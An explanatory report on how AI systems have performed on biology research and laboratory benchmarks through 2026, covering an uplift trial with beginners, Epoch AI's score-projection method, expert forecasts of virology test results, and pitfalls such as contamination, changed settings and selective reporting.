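The AI system Robin searched for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Over repeated rounds, it proposed experiments and analysed the results, while people did the bench work. Ghareeb and colleagues, who built Robin, report that it identified ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. In cell experiments, the drug helped retinal cells clear away debris, an ability that may be impaired in the disease. These experiments tested the proposed mechanism, but only a trial in patients could show whether the drug preserves sight.

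Kosmos analyses existing datasets and searches the literature for hours at a time. Its developers credit it with seven discoveries in fields that include neuroscience and statistical genetics. Three matched findings that researchers had already made but had not published, or had released only as preprints. A match with an unpublished finding is a fairly strong check, because Kosmos could not have had access to the answer, but a preprint might have been in its training data.

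A list of seven successes also doesn't show how often Kosmos is wrong. Mitchener and colleagues, who developed it, had scientists check individual statements from its reports. About 79% were accurate, but the figure fell to about 58% for statements that combined or interpreted results. Those are the statements a scientist would base the next experiment on, and a wrong one could waste months of laboratory work.

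### Why good answers don't always help

The most common explanation for the gap between scores and help is a lack of hands-on skill, and there is some evidence for it. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a written description. OpenAI's robot had much the same problem when it followed a good procedure but got a tenth of the colonies.

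But AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If hand skill were the main obstacle, AI should have helped least there. Cell culture also went better than Hong and colleagues expected in both groups. AI made no visible difference to the success rate in cloning, where much of the difficulty is in choosing the right DNA pieces and reagents. The models got these choices wrong in the recorded conversations, so the problem in cloning was partly the quality of their answers, and the multiple-choice cloning questions had not revealed it.

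Models also perform worse when people use them than when they are tested alone. The best evidence comes from the study of written tasks, in which the models alone often scored higher than beginners who had their help. The beginners must have asked poor questions, or rejected or misused some good answers. Hong and colleagues saw signs of the same problem. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones, and its members' trust in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks.

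Within the AI group, participants who used the models more did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture. Extra use may still have helped, since people who are stuck probably ask more questions, which could hide a benefit. A trial could test this by giving some participants much more than four hours of training.

Missing context is a plausible explanation, but there is less direct evidence for it. A beginner's request may leave out details that a benchmark question would include, such as that the cells looked cloudy or that the tube sat on the bench over lunch. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so the models had to rely on those participants' descriptions. Yet people who uploaded more pictures did no better at cell culture. GPT-5's task was much easier in OpenAI's cloning project, where scientists returned a clear measurement after every round, but that project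 differed from the trial in too many other ways to isolate the effect of context.

Finally, experiments take time that a faster answer does not save. If desk work takes up a share d of a project and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − d) + d / k)

If reading, planning and analysis take 30% of a project and AI does them ten times as fast, the whole project is only 1.37 times as fast, because the cells still need days to grow. AI can save more time if better planning avoids a failed experiment. In the trial, the AI group was ahead at nearly every intermediate step when the eight weeks ended. A longer trial might therefore have found a bigger difference in completed tasks, but it might also have given the internet group time to catch up.

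## How fast did each task improve, and did forecasts hold?

Scores rose on most of these tasks between 2023 and late 2026, and models overtook human experts on several tests. Open-ended questions about laboratory protocols are the clearest exception. Forecasters surveyed around 2025 expected models to take longer than they did to match specialists on a written virology test, but overestimated how well beginners using AI would do in the laboratory.

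### Progress by task

The table compares scores only within one version of a benchmark and, as far as possible, under the same conditions. Many tasks therefore have a shorter record, because testers kept changing the questions or the tools. The September 2025 column gives Epoch AI's assessment, where it made one.

| Task | Benchmark | First comparable score | Latest comparable score | Expert baseline | September 2025 | Late 2026 |
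|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School and college questions | MMLU, college biology | 80% (Chinchilla, 2022) | 95% (GPT-4, 2023) | About 90%, estimated | Solved | No longer useful |
| Graduate exam questions | GPQA Diamond, all subjects | 39% (GPT-4, late 2023) | 96% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 70% | Steady progress | Saturated |
| Literature questions | LitQA3, with search | 85% (GPT-5.2 Pro, early 2026) | 87% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) | None | Steady progress | High, little recent change |
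| Reading a supplied figure | FigQA, no tools | 59% (Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026) | 89% (Claude Mythos 5, June 2026) | 77% | Not in the task table | Above experts |
| Databases | DbQA2 | 45% (Gemini 3 Pro, early 2026) | None (74% with better tools, June 2026) | None | Not in the task table | Improving, speed unclear |
| Protocol troubleshooting | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 44% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 41% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 54% (80th percentile) | Steady progress | Below the expert baseline |
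| Practical virology | Virology Capabilities Test | 35% (o1, December 2024) | 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) | 22% | Not in the task table | Far above experts |
| DNA sequences | SeqQA, no specialist tools | Far below experts (2024) | 85% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) | 79% | Not in the task table | Above experts |
| Complete cloning plans | BenchBench-Cloning | 27% (GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) | None | None | Not in the task table | Most plans fail |
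| Short bioinformatics analyses | BixBench, OpenAI's figures | 61% (GPT-5, a 2025 model) | 75% (GPT-Rosalind, 2026) | None | No clear progress yet | Mostly saturated |
| Carrying out a study's analysis | BixBench3 | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026) | 52% (Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026) | None | No test yet | About half the outputs pass |
| Choosing the analysis method | GeneBench-Pro | 5% (GPT-5.2, a late-2025 model) | 29% (GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026) | None | No test yet | Low but rising fast |

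A few of these pairs are imperfect comparisons. Mythos 5 had more tools on LitQA3 than GPT-5.2 Pro, and the latest virology score excludes questions the model refused. The two protocol scores are only two months apart, which is too short to establish a trend, though TroubleshootingBench scores were also flat at the time.

Half of the rows, including all three on data analysis, have no expert baseline. For those tasks, the scores show that models improved but not how close they came to matching a competent scientist.

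### How Epoch AI projects a score

Percentage points are a poor measure of speed. A model that goes from 50% to 60% has removed a fifth of its errors, while one that goes from 85% to 95% has removed two thirds of them. Epoch AI allows for this by fitting an S-shaped curve, which climbs slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again near the top. The method has three steps:

1. Keep only record scores, meaning those from models that were plausibly the best when they came out.
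2. Convert each score to a chance-normalised score between 0 and 1.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the rescaled scores against time.

The curve is

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where s is the rescaled score, t is time, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. In practice this means that the odds of a right answer, s / (1 − s), grow by the same factor every month.

Suppose the best model on an invented four-option test gets 40% of the questions right, and a year later the best model gets 62.5%. The rescaled scores are 0.20 and 0.50. The odds have gone from 0.25 to 1, a fourfold rise in 12 months. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9, so the odds have to grow ninefold from there. At the same pace, that takes

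12 × ln 9 / ln 4 ≈ 19 months

If the second score had been 0.40 instead of 0.50, the odds would have grown only 2.7-fold in the first year and would still have to grow 13.5-fold, which would take about 32 months. On an open-response test of 100 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so luck in a single result could move the forecast by more than a year. Fitting curves to more than two scores, as Epoch AI does, helps, but many biology benchmarks had only a handful of record scores by 2025.

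The odds also allow a fairer comparison of how fast each task improved. On GPQA Diamond, they doubled about every five months between late 2023 and September 2026. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they took about 15 months to double. On GeneBench-Pro, they doubled every two months on average from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of the all-or-nothing marking.

GPQA also offers a rough check on the method. GPT-4's 39% in late 2023 and o1's 78% in September 2024 rescale to 0.19 and 0.71. A curve through those two points reaches 92% about five months later, in early 2025. Gemini 3 Pro reached 92% in November 2025, about nine months later than the curve predicted. One reason may be that o1 was the first of a new kind of model, trained to reason at length, which made the curve unusually steep. The last few questions that models still get wrong on a test are also often the hardest, or have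 wrong answers in the key.

Epoch AI acknowledges that errors in a test may make a perfect score impossible, but expected this to have little effect on the fitted curve because most of its scores were well below any such ceiling. That argument is reasonable for the middle of the curve, but less so for the date on which models "solve" a benchmark, which depends on the top of the curve.

The curve also does not account for how much computing power or data went into each model. Epoch AI draws a 90% prediction interval around it and warns that the true uncertainty is larger. The approach assumes that companies keep scaling up computing power as they have, and it works only for tasks on which models have already begun to improve.

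### How the 2025 expectations turned out

Epoch AI expected models to solve open-ended protocol questions by 2030. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% in July 2026. If "solved" means 90%, the odds of success would have to double about every 15 months until the end of 2030. That is a modest pace, and almost exactly the rate of improvement on the Virology Capabilities Test.

The forecast could therefore still come true, but the 2026 scores give it little support. GPT-6 Astra scored no higher than Sol, although it was the stronger model on most other work. If ambiguous questions keep the highest achievable score below 90%, the forecast will fail for a reason that has little to do with biology.

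The assessment that BixBench showed no clear progress aged much faster. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, OpenAI's chart for that launch gives these scores for a single attempt at each question:

| Model | BixBench |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.2 | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2% |
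| GPT-Rosalind | 75.1% |

(The article's text assigns some of these scores to different models. The list here follows its caption to the chart, which is more complete.)

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a month before Epoch AI's report. If OpenAI's figure is right, a model that could answer most of the questions already existed when the benchmark seemed to show no progress, but no one had published its score. Epoch AI had not predicted slow progress, so this isn't really a failed forecast, but it suggests that flat scores on a new benchmark may only mean that few people have run the test.

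BixBench scores rose after that, but the size of the rise depends on who measured it. OpenAI's chart gives GPT-5.2 69.8%, while Phylo measured 38.5% for the same model with OpenAI's agent software. Both figures are more than twice the 17% that the best model got at launch in March 2025, so scores clearly improved. However, FutureHouse's 17% and OpenAI's 75% come from two kinds of test, so a line drawn between them would not show the rate of improvement on either.

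Epoch AI was slightly early in listing interpreting figures among the subjects where models had recently solved some of the first multiple-choice benchmarks. Anthropic first reported a model that beat the experts on FigQA in April 2026.

More broadly, it expected that AI would probably saturate the existing benchmarks for desk research and protocol debugging by 2030. By late 2026, AI had largely saturated those for exams and short data analyses. On literature questions, models scored well above the 2024 human scores. The forecast was too cautious for most desk work, and AI still needed more time only on the protocol questions.

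### Experts expected the virology result years later

In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top general forecasters when an AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most expected this to happen after 2030.

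The institute and SecureBio then found that o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. Most forecasts were therefore too late by more than five years, even though matching a top team is harder than beating a typical virologist. A year later, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 exceeded all the expert scores on its written biology tests.

Some of the error may have come from misjudging how AI already compared with experts, rather than how fast it would improve. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, already scored above the average expert. A forecaster who expected virologists to do well on a virology test and existing AI to be far behind would have predicted a long wait, even with a realistic view of how fast models improve.

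The mistake mattered because the participants had also estimated how such a result would affect the risk of an epidemic. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The participants had treated AI matching the top team as a scenario for the next decade when it was about to happen. The early date does not confirm their estimate of the added risk, which is a separate judgement.

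### Forecasters expected too much of beginners with AI

In its second study, the institute asked 77 people to predict the main result of the 2025 laboratory trial, the share of beginners who would complete all three core tasks. They included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, along with 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues report these median forecasts:

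| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. This time the forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction, with AI doing less than people expected.

The trial was small, so its 95% intervals are wide, but the median forecast of 27% for people with AI is still far above that group's interval of about 2% to 13%. The forecast of 12% for the internet group is within that group's interval of 3% to 14%. The forecasters' main error was therefore overestimating how often people with AI would succeed.

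The median forecasts also imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, an effect the trial could not rule out. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but they implied the smallest relative benefit, about 1.3-fold, which was closest to what the trial found. The virologists apparently had a realistic idea of how much a chatbot adds but greatly overestimated what a beginner can do in eight weeks, and those who have done cell culture for years may have forgotten how long it took them to learn.

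Parry and colleagues found that the most accurate fifth of forecasters over 12 questions included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. The differences between the groups' forecasts were not statistically significant, but the groups' order stayed the same in more than three quarters of random resamplings.

After seeing the result, 65 of the participants predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. These forecasts are cautious, and perhaps too close to the first trial's result. The middle half of the predictions for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, which is a narrower range than chance alone would produce if a trial of this size were repeated. With 77 people and a true success rate of 7%, chance would typically move the result by about three points either way.

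Two questions are too few to establish a general bias. But people forecasting a test score mainly have to judge the models, whereas those forecasting the trial also had to allow for contaminated cells, missed sessions and people who ask the wrong question.

### Contamination

A trend can be misleading for several other reasons, even when every published score is accurate. Contamination, for example, tends to make it too steep. The longer a benchmark has been public, the more likely its questions are to be in a new model's training data, so the latest scores are the most likely to be affected.

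The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, a month after LABBench2 came out, with a caveat that the model's knowledge in some areas may stop at January 2025. The benchmark's questions could therefore have been in the training data, but neither the cutoff date nor a high score is enough to show whether they were.

The best check is a set of questions that the developer has never had access to. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which outside organisations, including Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. Encryption prevents Google from using the questions to prepare later models. This would protect new tests, but it can't correct the scores on old ones.

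Epoch AI argues that overfitting, or tuning a model too closely to a test, matters less for long-term trends than for comparing two models on one day. Developers overfitted to past benchmarks too, and the underlying abilities still improved. This is a good argument that abilities will keep improving, but a weaker one for trusting a projected date, because inflated scores make that date earlier, as Epoch AI accepts.

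### Changed settings and selective reporting

Scores can be quite stable when testers keep the settings the same. Generality Labs reran GPT-5.2 on six LABBench2 tests, and its scores differed from those of Laurent and colleagues by at most four points. The largest difference, on questions about supplied figures (52.5% against 56.4%), is within the margin of error for 101 questions.

Changing the settings can easily have a larger effect than that. GPT-5.2 scored 66.3% on those figure questions with tools and a high reasoning setting. OpenAI reported that a "Pro" mode raised GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate on GeneBench-Pro from 28.7% to 31.5%. This might explain most of the model's rise to 32.3% in September.

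Refusals can make a newer model look worse than an older one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 placed second on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond ranking with its fallback model, and 94th when refusals counted as failures. Epoch AI keeps only record scores, so the lower result would not pull its curve down, but readers would not see it either.

Developers also decide which results to publish. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* reports that the company's specialised life-science model beat GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 LABBench2 tasks and improved most on cloning. If each task were equally likely to go to either model, GPT-Rosalind would win at least six of the 11 half the time. The cloning test has only 14 questions. GPT-Rosalind may well be the better model for biologists, but this result is very weak evidence of that.

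Safety reports are often more useful than launch pages for tracking progress because developers repeat the same tests for each model and report the results even when they are unflattering. For example, the safety report for OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* says the model did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro on its biological and chemical evaluations, which a launch page would probably have left out. The report explains that OpenAI had not trained the model specifically on virology.

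### Harder replacements

When models saturate a benchmark, its designers usually replace it with a harder one, and scores fall. For example, Laurent and colleagues measured a drop of 26 to 46 points between LAB-Bench and LABBench2, although the models had not become worse.

On the invented curve above, where the odds quadruple each year, a fall from 0.80 to 0.45 would cancel about 14 months of progress. A chart joining the two benchmarks would show a sharp drop in early 2026. The only sound way to link the series is to run the same models on both, as Laurent and colleagues did.

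Replacement benchmarks also make AI look permanently mediocre at biology, because their designers choose tasks that current models fail. LifeSciBench has 750 tasks, including 171 that none of the models tested by Liu and colleagues passed. That leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, but the average score depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the models' ability.

### Do the high LABBench2 totals use the same tests?

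The opposite problem arose with the LABBench2 scores in Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. All six models in its table scored above 80%, while the best average on the leaderboard kept by Laurent and colleagues was 60.9%:

| Model | LABBench2 in Google's table |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% |
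| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.1% |

Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026), a review by a browser company, points out that the announcement omits the question version, the sample size and, for most tests, the tools. Readers therefore can't tell from the announcement whether the totals cover the same tests as the leaderboard.

Some arithmetic suggests that they don't. In June, Anthropic published Mythos 5's scores on five of the leaderboard's 15 tests (literature, figures, tables, supplementary files and databases), and they average 71%. Claude Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 on BioMysteryBench. If it was also about as good on these five tests, Opus 5 would need to average 91% on the other ten to reach 84.2% overall. The best leaderboard scores on those ten average 73%, including 62% for protocols, 44% for DNA sequences and 36% for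 cloning.

Weighting each test by its number of questions barely changes the requirement, which becomes 89%. Models with good software might have scored almost perfectly on the sequence tasks, which make up almost a third of the remaining questions. Similar gains on protocols and cloning are less plausible, given how models did on other protocol and cloning tests in the same months. A narrower selection of tests seems more likely, such as one that supplies the figures as images or leaves out cloning.

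Google's table may compare models tested under different conditions. Its BioMysteryBench scores for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 match Anthropic's own to the decimal, so Google probably copied them. Its LABBench2 scores for competitors could also have come from other companies' reports.

The safest comparison in the table is between Google's two models, which came out three weeks apart. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored four points higher than 3.7 Flash. According to Tabbit, Google said in its announcement that the newer model takes more reasoning steps and calls tools repeatedly on complex tasks, so some of those four points may come from extra computing time. The 25-point gap between the leaderboard's best average and Google's best total can't be treated as progress until someone runs the same model on both versions.
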